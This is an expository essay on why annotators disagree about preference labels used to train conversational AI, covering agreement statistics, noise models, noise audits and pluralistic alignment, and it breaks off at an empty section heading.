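# Annotator disagreement: noise, differing values, or no settled answer

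## What a preference label measures and how agreement is scored

Annotator disagreement occurs when people label the same material differently. It matters for conversational AI systems because developers train them on preference labels. A preference label records one person's choice of the better of two responses to the same request, or their rating of a single response. Annotators often disagree on these labels, and how a developer should train on them depends on whether the disagreement reflects noise, differing values, or the lack of a settled answer.

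Suppose a user writes that a colleague has just got the promotion the user wanted, and that the whole team meets tomorrow morning. Response A lays out a plan to congratulate the colleague briefly, book time with the manager and ask which criteria decided the promotion. Response B mostly discusses the user's disappointment, advises against any big decision this week and asks what hurts most. Ten sensible annotators read both responses, and six choose A.

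When ten annotators split six to four between two responses, the split can be read in three ways. On the noise reading, one response is better by a shared standard, and some annotators missed this because they rushed or misread something. On the pluralist reading, the two groups want different things from an assistant, and each is right about what it wants. On the underdetermination reading, neither the question nor the annotators' attitudes determine which response is better, and the annotators chose only because the task required a choice.

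Some disagreement may come from the instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to someone else. Two people who vote differently on the promotion may agree about the two responses and differ only about what "helpful" means. So it helps to distinguish the label from its target, which is whatever the developer wants the label to measure.

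### From labels to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard procedure, starts with annotators comparing pairs of responses. For example, in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants saw two responses side by side to requests from their own ChatGPT histories and picked one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Other tasks use a forced choice, with no middle option, so the annotator has to pick a winner. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that takes a request and a response and returns a single score, to match the annotators' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they adjust the chat model so that its responses score highly.

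The link between scores and choices is usually this formula, where R is the score:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A, a gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The six-to-four split over the promotion corresponds to a gap of about 0.4.

That 0.4 fits a population in which six people in ten always choose A and four always choose B, but it fits equally well one in which everybody chooses A six times out of ten. The reward model learns the same number in both cases. Since A has the higher score, further training pushes the chat model towards answers like A for every user, including the four in ten who may steadily prefer B. Ghafouri and colleagues state the assumptions behind this procedure, which are that each annotator has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels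 recovers the true signal when annotators differ.

### What goes into one rating

Measurement theory offers a way to take a rating apart. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, set out the version that medical researchers use, and Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt the same tradition to annotation. In the form needed here:

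rating = overall average + item effect + annotator effect + item-by-annotator effect + occasion noise

The item effect is how far annotators in general rate this response above or below the average one. The annotator effect is how strict this person is, since some people give lower marks to everything. The item-by-annotator effect is this person's view of this item after accounting for their strictness and the general opinion of the item. Chew and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "You're being ridiculous", which one annotator marks as offensive on two occasions and another marks as inoffensive both times. Occasion noise is variation in a person's rating from one day to another, caused by things like tiredness or distraction.

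When annotators compare two responses instead of rating them one at a time, differences in strictness cancel out, because a harsh annotator would lower both scores by the same amount. The remaining annotator effect is a general bias, such as a habit of picking the response on the left.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* summarises the popular names that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use for three of these terms. Level noise corresponds to strictness, as when some judges pass heavier sentences than others for bank robbery. Pattern noise corresponds to the item-by-annotator effect, as when underwriters price one particular policy differently. Occasion noise keeps its name, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days. The vocabulary is handy, but calling the item-by-annotator effect "noise" assumes that it is noise, which is the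 point in dispute.

It is also the term that ordinary data cannot isolate. Suppose Ana and Ben each rate two responses, P and Q, once on a scale from 1 to 7. The overall average is 4. P and Ana each average one point above that, and Q and Ben each average one point below. Adding these effects gives the third column, and the fourth shows what they leave unexplained.

| Rating | First day | Item and strictness alone | Left over | Second day, if the leftover is a stable view | Second day, if it is occasion noise |
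|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on P | 7 | 6 | +1 | 7 | 5 |
| Ana on Q | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben on P | 3 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben on Q | 3 | 2 | +1 | 3 | 1 |

With only the first day's ratings, nobody can say whether Ana has a special liking for P or was in a good mood when it came up. The last two columns are equally compatible with the first day, and they call for opposite treatment: in one case the extra point belongs to Ana's view, and in the other it disappears when she averages her two ratings. More annotators do not help, because each new person brings one more leftover of the same mixed kind. The same person has to judge the same item again. (A forced choice, which keeps the winner and throws away the margin, hides even more.)

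In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of the comparisons. The figure was 58.6% when they had first said "slightly better" and only 73.9% even when they had said "much better". Ten people is a small group, but the result is a reason not to treat a single round of labels as a record of settled taste.

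*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) estimates the relative sizes of these terms from real ratings. Three annotators rated the emojis that several language models had produced for a set of sentences. Of the variance that the analysis assigned to random factors, annotator strictness made up 29.1%, the item-by-annotator effect 22.9% and the item 7.3%, with a residual of 32.6%. Dropping one annotator could change which model ranked first, and it moved Claude 3 Haiku between first place and last. The analysis could estimate an item-by-annotator effect because each annotator saw each sentence several times, with emojis from different models. The residual presumably still mixes momentary error with the annotator's view of each specific output. Judging emojis is very subjective, so these proportions should not carry over to tasks such as rating coding answers.

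Having each person judge an item again can show that a disagreement is stable, but not why. A stable disagreement may come from values, from interpretation or from a mistake that someone makes every time. Chew and colleagues similarly caution that, in their own method, annotators may align consistently because they share a crude shortcut, or because some are specialists and others novices.

### Scoring agreement

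Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives the example of finding gene-renaming passages in a text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which about 200 qualify. If two annotators each marked 200 words or symbols and had none in common, they would still agree that 98% of the text contains no renaming.

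Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement that two people would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label, then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

If two annotators agree on 70% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.4, meaning their agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect.

Correcting for chance can considerably change how consistent a dataset looks. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose independently among four preference options. All three agreed on 39.18% of samples, compared with 6.25% for random guessing, and the paper calls this a high level of consistency. In another 52.54% of samples, two annotators agreed and the third did not, so one of the three pairs of annotators matched. Pairwise agreement across all samples was therefore about 57%. Uniform guessing would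 give 25%, so the chance-corrected figure is about 0.42, and it would be lower if annotators used some options more than others.

Kappa falls when one label dominates, even if the raters agree just as often. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares invented tables of 100 items in which two raters agree on 85. In one table, each rater says yes about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.70. In another, the raters say yes to 90 and 85 items, chance agreement rises to 78%, and kappa drops to 0.32. Kappa discounts most of the matches in the second table because two people who nearly always say yes will usually agree by chance. The score then depends heavily on the rare label, on which the raters agreed poorly. At least one of them said no to 20 items, but both said no to only 5.

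*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports an extreme case. Two annotators judged whether 400 requests to an assistant were natural and answerable, and agreed on 97.75% of them, with a kappa of −0.010. One rejected three requests and the other rejected six different ones. On another question about the same 400 situations, where both answers were common, the same two people reached 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985. The −0.010 therefore means that the data offer no evidence of agreement about the exceptions, not that the annotators were careless. This is useful to know for harm labels, which are often meant to find the exceptions, but kappa's sensitivity to the mix of labels also makes it hard to compare across datasets.

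Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is defined as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, Krippendorff (2011) gives an example in which two observers sort ten items into two categories and match on six. Since 14 of their 20 judgments fall in one category, the disagreement expected by chance is about 44%. The observed disagreement is 40%, only slightly lower, so alpha is just 0.095. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It can also give larger mismatches more weight. In another of Krippendorff's examples, alpha for the same data is 0.743 when all mismatches count equally and 0.849 when larger ones count more.

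Artstein reports that computational linguists customarily treat an agreement score of 0.8 as the threshold for reliable annotation, with some tolerance for lower scores. Judgments about values tend to fall below that threshold. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), alpha among human annotators on ten questions about hateful comments ranged from 0.54, for whether a comment treats a group as lower in status, to 0.81, for respect.

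A single agreement figure can also hide a difference between easy and hard items. Artstein describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies, with an overall alpha of 0.786. Alpha was 0.794 on replies that addressed the question but 0.097, close to chance, on evasive replies, which made up about half the data. Similarly, a preference dataset with many obvious pairs could have a respectable overall alpha even if its annotators agreed at close to chance on the contested pairs.

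The usual measure for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, which is the variance of the item effects in the sum above divided by the total variance. It measures reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from the items judged rather than from who judged them or when. If item effects have a variance of 3, strictness 2 and everything else 5, the correlation is 3/10, or 0.30. That version measures absolute agreement. A consistency version leaves strictness out of the denominator and gives 3/8, or 0.375. According to *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, consistency is enough for ranking faces by attractiveness, but choosing those above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Both versions combine the item-by-annotator effect and occasion noise in "everything else". Liljequist and colleagues merge the two terms explicitly because, in their model,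 the sum of two random terms behaves exactly like one. A low intraclass correlation therefore doesn't help decide between the noise reading and the pluralist reading.

### Averaging several judges

Averaging makes scores more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the amount. If one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With r = 0.3 and k = 4, the reliability of the averaged label is 1.2/1.9, or about 0.63. At r = 0.3, item effects supply 30% of the variance in a single label. Averaging four independent judges keeps that 30 but divides the other 70 by four, to 17.5, so the reliability is 30/47.5, or 0.63. It passes 0.8 with ten judges and reaches 0.9 with twenty-one. With only one label per pair, it stays at 0.3, which also limits how accurate any reward model can look when scored against those labels.

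The 70 that shrinks includes stable personal views as well as passing error. With a thousand annotators, the promotion question might settle firmly at 60% for A. The formula is correct on both the noise and pluralist readings of that result. On the noise reading, the result is strong evidence for A, while on the pluralist reading it is a precise estimate of how the population divides and no reason to give A to someone in the other 40%.

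### Agreement and correctness

Averaging also doesn't remove errors that annotators share. If every annotator overrates long, confident answers, that error becomes part of the item effect and raises agreement. For example, five people without medical training may all prefer a fluent response with the wrong drug dose to a clumsy one with the right dose. Their unanimous label would be wrong, at least if the target was accuracy.

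Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish reliability, which is a rater's agreement with another rater, from validity, which is agreement with a gold standard. Artstein treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for correct labels. That argument assumes guidelines that define one correct label for each item. If people legitimately differ, low agreement between them is not evidence that any one person's label misrepresents that person's preference. The relevant check is then self-agreement, or how often someone gives the same label to the same item twice. However, Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent while judging something the developer did not ask about.

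Language models used as raters can agree closely with one another and still differ from human raters. In *Rating the Raters*, nine models agreed among themselves more than the human raters did on nine of the ten questions. On whether a comment was hate speech, the models' alpha was 0.861 and the humans' was 0.662, yet the models' average agreement with the median human answer was lower than on any other question. Agreement among models can't substitute for a gold standard, although the median human answer isn't one either.

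Developers can also produce agreement by choosing whom to ask. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), when OpenAI selected labelers for InstructGPT, an early model trained on preference labels, it counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and the screening makes sense for that goal. But if the goal is to capture the preferences of the model's eventual users, the screening removes some of the disagreement before anyone can measure it.

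## The case that disagreement is noise around one answer

If disagreement is noise around one answer, annotators don't have to be experts. When each one is right a little more often than wrong, a majority of them can be right much more often than any one alone. The Marquis de Condorcet made this argument about votes in 1785, and it applies directly to preference labels.

Suppose one response in every pair is better, and each annotator picks it 70% of the time, independently of the others. With three annotators, all three pick the better response with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five annotators and 92.2% with eleven.

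Low agreement is therefore compatible with a single correct answer. Two of these annotators give the same label only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), although each usually picks the better response. Even a close vote is informative. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, and ten of these annotators split six to four for A over the promotion, four votes on each side cancel out. The remaining two votes make the odds (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, in favor of A, which is an 84% chance that A is better.

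The argument assumes that all the annotators share one right answer and that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Adding annotators makes the majority less accurate when each one is usually wrong. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time and a majority of five 31.7%.

### Working out who is reliable

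A majority vote counts everyone equally, which wastes information if some annotators are much better than others. A developer with a set of correct labels could check each person's record, but usually there is no such set. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed the same problem in patient records, where many entries are subject to error and the true answer may be unavailable. Their method estimates the answers and the error rates together:

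1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates: how often they say B when the answer is A, and how often they say A when it is B. Calculate also how common each answer is.
3. Use those rates to estimate the labels again, as probabilities. The probability of an answer is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by each annotator's chance of giving the label they gave if that answer were true.
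4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose step 2 puts Dana's accuracy at 90% and Eli's and Finn's at 60%. On the next pair, Dana picks A and the other two pick B. If both answers are equally common, the odds for A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The method gives A an 80% chance of being better, although the majority voted for B.

Keeping separate error rates for each answer also helps with annotators who lean one way. An annotator might mark 95% of harmful responses as harmful, but also half of the harmless ones. A "harmful" label from this person raises the odds that the response is harmful by a factor of only 1.9 (0.95/0.5), while a "harmless" label raises the odds that it is harmless tenfold (0.5/0.05).

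The method is still in use. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it to labels from two language models. Two annotators can't outvote each other, so the study starts from 400 human labels instead of a majority vote. There is also a mathematical guarantee. *Spectral Methods meet EM* (2014) proves that, with a better starting guess and enough annotators and items, a version of the method recovers every true label with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. (When each pair has only one label, noise-robust training losses build an assumed error rate into the training instead.)

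### Reading a split vote as a small gap

Annotators agree almost unanimously on some pairs and split evenly on others. A fixed accuracy of 70% can't explain this, because large groups would then split about 70 to 30 on every pair. The Bradley-Terry model lets the split depend on the gap between the two responses. Statisticians have used it since the 1950s to rank competitors from pairwise results. In its original form, competitors A and B have positive strengths a and b, and A beats B with probability a/(a + b). If each score R is the logarithm of the strength, this probability becomes σ(R(A) − R(B)), the formula that most reward models use to link scores to choices.

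One derivation of the formula treats disagreement as noise. It assumes that each response has a fixed quality, the same for everyone. Each time annotators read a response, they perceive its quality plus a random error, and they choose the response that looks better. If the errors follow a skewed bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula gives the exact probability that an annotator chooses A. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of about 1.8. A 90/10 split implies a quality gap of 2.2, while a 60/40 split implies a gap of 0.4, less than a quarter of that standard deviation. In this model, a 60/40 split means that A is better, but by so little that many annotators miss it.

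On this account, people disagree most about the pairs where the choice matters least, and a wrong label on a near-tie does little damage. In the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants reversed themselves more often when they had called a response only slightly better, which fits this account. A developer can test the model by checking whether the gaps between responses add up. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time. But in this model a 50/50 vote always means a gap of zero, even if half the annotators strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B.

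### Noise audits

These models assume random error. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue that it is common, even among professionals who are supposed to reach the same answer. In *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is 'Noise.'* (2021), they describe 48 underwriters at a large insurance company who priced the same risks. Executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

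Kahneman calls this kind of study a noise audit. As he explained to Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, an organization takes people who do interchangeable jobs, gives them the same realistic case, asks for a precise answer such as a dollar figure, and measures the spread. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. The spread matters because of an identity:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

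Here bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Noise then divides further. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply the scheme to cancer specialists and give the second formula:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise includes occasion noise in this version.

The best-known example predates the term. In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues gave US federal judges 16 invented cases of bank robbery or fraud, each with seven facts, such as the offender's record and the sum involved. The 208 judges in the analysis gave an average prison sentence of seven years. Kahneman and colleagues report that two randomly chosen judges differed on the same case by more than three and a half years on average.

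The facts of the case explained 45% of the variance in prison time. The judges' general severity, which is level noise, explained 21%. The other 34% came from interactions. At least 22.8 percentage points of this was pattern noise, meaning that particular judges reacted differently to particular features, above all to whether the crime was robbery or fraud. Each judge sentenced each case only once, so Clancy and colleagues could not measure occasion noise, but other studies have. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein cite software developers whose estimates for the same task on two different days differed by 71% on average. Wine judges also often contradict themselves when they taste the same wine again.

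*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) examines a Polish judicial exam in which 232 candidates sentenced the same defendant. Busy judges may not try very hard on invented cases, but these candidates had 390 minutes and a court file of over 100 pages, and their careers depended on the result. According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Inattention can hardly explain this spread, so giving annotators more time may not produce agreement either.

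Annotators also disagree on questions that sound trivial. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had 244 crowdworkers judge whether 2,000 sentences like "He drinks apple" were plausible, with five people judging each sentence. Noise in the labels changed estimates of ChatGPT's performance by more than 4%. Few people would judge such sentences by their personal values, so some of the disagreement is presumably error.

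### Why scatter can be unfair when nobody knows the answer

Kahneman and colleagues compare judgments to shots at a target. Someone who sees only the back of the target can't tell how close the shots came to the bull's-eye, but can see how far apart they are. If there is one correct answer, that spread is enough to establish error. Suppose two judges give the same defendant five years and nine years. If the right sentence is seven, both are off by two years, and the average squared error is 4. If the right sentence is five, one judge is correct and the other is off by four years, so the average is 8. Whatever the right sentence is, the average is at least 4.

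Errors also don't cancel out across different people. A company that overcharges one customer and undercharges another by the same amount has made two mistakes, even though its average price is right. Kahneman and colleagues cite a study of US asylum cases, assigned to judges at random, in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant can reasonably object to this without knowing which judge was right, because the result depended heavily on which judge was assigned, and that had nothing to do with the application.

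The same objection applies to preference labels when only one annotator labels each pair. Whether a model learns to refuse a borderline request may then depend on who happened to label similar requests.

But the comparison assumes that everyone aimed at the same bull's-eye, and the back of the target doesn't show whether they did. If five people aimed at five different marks and all hit them, the holes would be just as scattered. Kahneman accepted a limit of this kind when he told Nesterak that noise means "unwanted variability", mainly in organizations that want to speak with one voice, and that nobody wants all film reviewers to be identical.

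A developer who gives everyone the same model has some reason to want it to answer consistently. This justifies settling on one answer, but it doesn't show that annotators who preferred a different one were mistaken. A pluralist can also object to the lottery, since it gives every user the preferences of whichever annotator was picked.

### Shared mistakes and points of view

The independence condition fails when something about a pair misleads most people in the same way. Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time on four pairs out of five, but only 30% of the time on the fifth, where the worse response sounds confident and most annotators prefer it. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but a majority of five annotators is right 78.6% of the time, down from 83.7%. As the group grows, that approaches 80%, because a very large majority is right about nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong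 about nearly all the misleading ones.

The Dawid-Skene method doesn't solve this if it has only the annotators' labels, because it will tend to treat the few who spotted the problem as the ones in error. Checked answers to some of the deceptive pairs would help.

Removing pattern noise, by contrast, may remove something worth keeping. Clancy and colleagues studied why some judges were harsher than others and found that, among 116 judges, attitudes and region explained about 40% of the variance in average prison time. Judges who cared more about keeping offenders away from the public gave longer sentences, and self-described liberals gave shorter ones.

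Judges also pursued different goals in the same case. A majority named the same main goal in only three of the 16 cases, and in many cases the judges who aimed at rehabilitation gave the least prison time. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentence, so some may have been rationalizing. Still, the paper concludes that the disparity is "not simply random divergence of opinion". This standard example of noise is therefore also evidence that judges disagree about what punishment is for.

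Defenders of the noise reading can reply that their models can account for such patterns. The Dawid-Skene error rates already correct for an annotator who calls too many things harmful. Chew and colleagues describe GLAD, a 2009 extension that also accounts for the difficulty of each item. A developer could also estimate how each annotator reacts to features such as length or tone. In the sentencing study, the contrast between robbery and fraud alone accounted for half of the variation from judges' reactions to particular features, so a few well-chosen parameters might capture much of this kind of variation.

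The standard version accounts for less disagreement than this suggests. It assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item with the same true label, as *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) sets out. Suppose ten annotators compare 100 pairs of responses. In 50 pairs, one response contains a factual mistake, and all ten people catch it. In the other 50, the responses differ only in length, and six people always prefer the shorter one while four prefer the longer. Starting from a majority vote, the method gives the six an accuracy of 100% and the four an accuracy of 50%. That is the same as coin-flipping, so the method then gives the four's votes no weight, even on the pairs with factual mistakes, where they were right every time.

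A parameter for length would restore their votes on the factual pairs. On the other 50, the model could fit the labels equally well by treating the four as biased towards long answers or the six as biased towards short ones. If its answers match those of the six, that is only because there are more of them. Chew and colleagues include a similar term in their model for an annotator's stable departure from the shared interpretation, and treat it as part of that person's "individual ground truth". Whether to subtract it or keep it depends on what the labels are supposed to measure.

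They also had annotators decide for themselves what counts as an error. Four people labeled 500 items according to whether one sentence followed from another, and explained their choices. Two months later they reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. The odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This is partly circular, because the analysis used the labels themselves to identify ambiguous items. But the odds that annotators rejected their own earlier label were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Four annotators are very few, and people may be generous to explanations that resemble their own thinking. Even so, many departures from the consensus do not seem to have been errors by the annotators' own standards.

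## The case that disagreement reflects different people's values

A developer who treats minority labels as errors needs a justification if annotators still stand by many of those labels two months later. Aroyo and Welty (2015) argued in *Truth Is a Lie* that there often isn't one. They asked people which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. One sentence described patients with kidney failure who show signs of a skin and organ disease after receiving gadolinium, a contrast agent used in scans. Some annotators chose "cause" and others chose "side effect". Both answers are reasonable, and most experts couldn't tell from the sentence which one applied.

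Aroyo and Welty also used disagreement to find unclear sentences. Annotators all agreed that a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus expresses treatment, but they split over a sentence about using DDT against typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. Aroyo and Welty therefore keep the count for every answer and calculate a clarity score, which is the largest count divided by the square root of the sum of the squared counts. A unanimous sentence scores 1, and the six-to-four vote over the promotion would score 6/√52, or 0.83. Sentences with low scores count for less in training.

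People usually respond to low agreement by writing longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty object that this raises agreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe in. For example, one set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as fixed, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to escape the chaos in the capital counted as locating her in the capital.

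Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative", which goes much further than these examples support. The contested sentences are vague, so two people with identical values could label them differently. Aroyo and Welty also treat some disagreement as error, since they mark annotators who consistently disagree with everyone else as low quality.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses "human label variation" to mean plausible differences between labels, whether they come from ambiguity, uncertainty or genuine disagreement, but not slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. For example, an annotator who would want a plan after losing a promotion doesn't contradict one who would want comfort.

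Plank sorts the available methods into those that resolve variation, by majority vote or by dropping contested items, and those that train on it. Variation also matters in evaluation. If annotators split 60/40 for A, a model that gives A a 60% chance and one that gives it 95% both match the majority label, and we can distinguish them only by comparing their predictions with the full split. But Plank concedes that separating error from signal is still an open problem. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed annotation research from 2020 to 2025, attribute the habit of treating disagreement as noise to a "positivistic fallacy". Even if they are right, someone still has to decide which labels are mistakes.

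### Three kinds of pluralistic model

Suppose a developer accepts that people want different answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to respond to these differences. The message about the lost promotion can illustrate them.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model gives all the reasonable answers. It would offer both the plan for tomorrow's meeting and the advice to let the disappointment settle first. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political views that the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if some evidence supports it or a significant part of the population would agree with it.
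- **Steerable pluralism:** the model adopts a perspective on request. A user who wants practical help gets the plan, and one who wants comfort gets comfort. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalization as a case of this.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If that population favors the plan 60% of the time, so does the model.

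Distributional and steerable models can serve users very differently. Suppose 60% of users always want a plan and 40% always want comfort. A model that always gives a plan satisfies 60% of them. A distributional model, which gives each answer as often as users prefer it, satisfies only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), because it often gives people the answer the other group wanted. A steerable model could satisfy everyone if it knew what each user wanted. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional models for simulating populations, such as when piloting a survey, and not as a general way to answer users.

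They also discuss drawbacks. An Overton answer can create false balance if the window includes poorly supported views. Steering by group can stereotype the people in it. A distributional model repeats harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* leaves open who decides what is reasonable or which population to match, and these choices are themselves contested. Overton answers also have to be long, which not everyone wants. (Work on them continues: *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give them.)

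In most of these arguments, variation matters because it helps a model serve people better. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that it is also worth preserving for its own sake (*Selbstzweck* is German for "end in itself"). They describe how researchers first discarded variation as noise and later used it as a signal to improve models. Because preference labels now shape systems that influence people's decisions and political beliefs, Xu et al. want datasets to preserve the variety of human values on principle.

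They propose that developers recruit annotators the way a good survey recruits respondents, publish each person's labels, and collect ratings and written judgments as well as comparisons. Where only one decision is possible, they suggest following courts, which issue a single ruling but record the dissents. None of this establishes how much of the variation reflects values. Keeping every label would also preserve careless ones. Xu and colleagues want to preserve only legitimate variation, but they acknowledge that it is difficult to distinguish from error in practice.

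### Why annotators prefer different responses

Aroyo and Welty's evidence comes from medical sentences, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied preference labels. They used individual labels from two datasets that had previously released only combined ones. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and could declare a tie or call one response slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues counted a one-point difference between two responses' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as significant.

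They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, but left out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes in four classes. These are the shares of diverging pairs that involve each cause:

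| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The request has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
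| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over one pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. The last row covers mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed and others may have found unimportant. Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) conclude that most disagreements come from factors such as style and underspecification rather than simple noise.

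But underspecification, which affects about a fifth of the pairs in both datasets, is not a difference in values. One user wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is database software). One response described itself as a robust, scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt. Two annotators with the same values and tastes could disagree about which is better because they guessed differently about what the user wanted. Asking the user would settle the disagreement without changing either annotator's view of what makes a good answer. Similarly, some disagreements about complexity depend on how much the annotator thinks the user already knows.

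Disagreements over length and format are more plausibly matters of taste. The pluralist reading covers taste, because people can legitimately prefer short answers, but "values" is too strong a word for such preferences. Disagreements over refusals come closer to moral disagreement. One MultiPref user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response refused and the other gave some. Safety accounts for 16% of diverging pairs in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2, so how much moral disagreement a dataset contains depends heavily on which requests the developer includes.

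The shares are also less certain than they look in the table. Researchers inferred the causes from the responses, without asking the annotators for their reasons. When three of the researchers assigned causes to another 50 pairs from each dataset, their alphas were 0.68 and 0.62, so they often chose different causes for the same pair. The analysis also has no repeated labels, so it can't show which of these preferences would have stayed the same if the annotators had labeled the pairs again.

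### Reward models and contested pairs

Many of the pairs that annotators disagree on are not near-ties. In 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing, some annotators found one response significantly better and others found the other significantly better. A few of these annotators may have misread something, but such strong preferences on both sides are hard to explain as failures to notice a tiny difference in quality.

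Standard reward models were about as confident when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For each test pair, the researchers recorded the probability that a reward model gave to the response it favored. A model trained on MultiPref's majority labels averaged 0.79 when no annotator had rejected the majority's choice, 0.80 on diverging pairs and 0.82 when there were significant preferences on both sides. This is partly because majority voting gives a three-to-one vote the same label as a unanimous one. But training on every individual label lowered all three averages and left them about as close together, at 0.67, 0.66 and 0.69. In HelpSteer2, the model trained on majority labels was slightly less confident about diverging pairs, at 0.72 against 0.75.

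Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different methods identify strongly contested pairs. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen strongly contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Standard reward models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that predict both the average opinion of each response and the spread of opinion did better, with a best score of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. This suggests that the text of two responses gives some indication of whether people will disagree about them, though these models often miss the disagreement.

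Language models that judge responses have the same problem. One named a winner in 74% of MultiPref pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and in 73% of pairs where agreement was high. Naming a winner when annotators disagree can penalize sensible behavior. In a public benchmark, one model answered six underspecified requests with a clarifying question, and the judge marked that reply down in five of them.

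### Differences between groups

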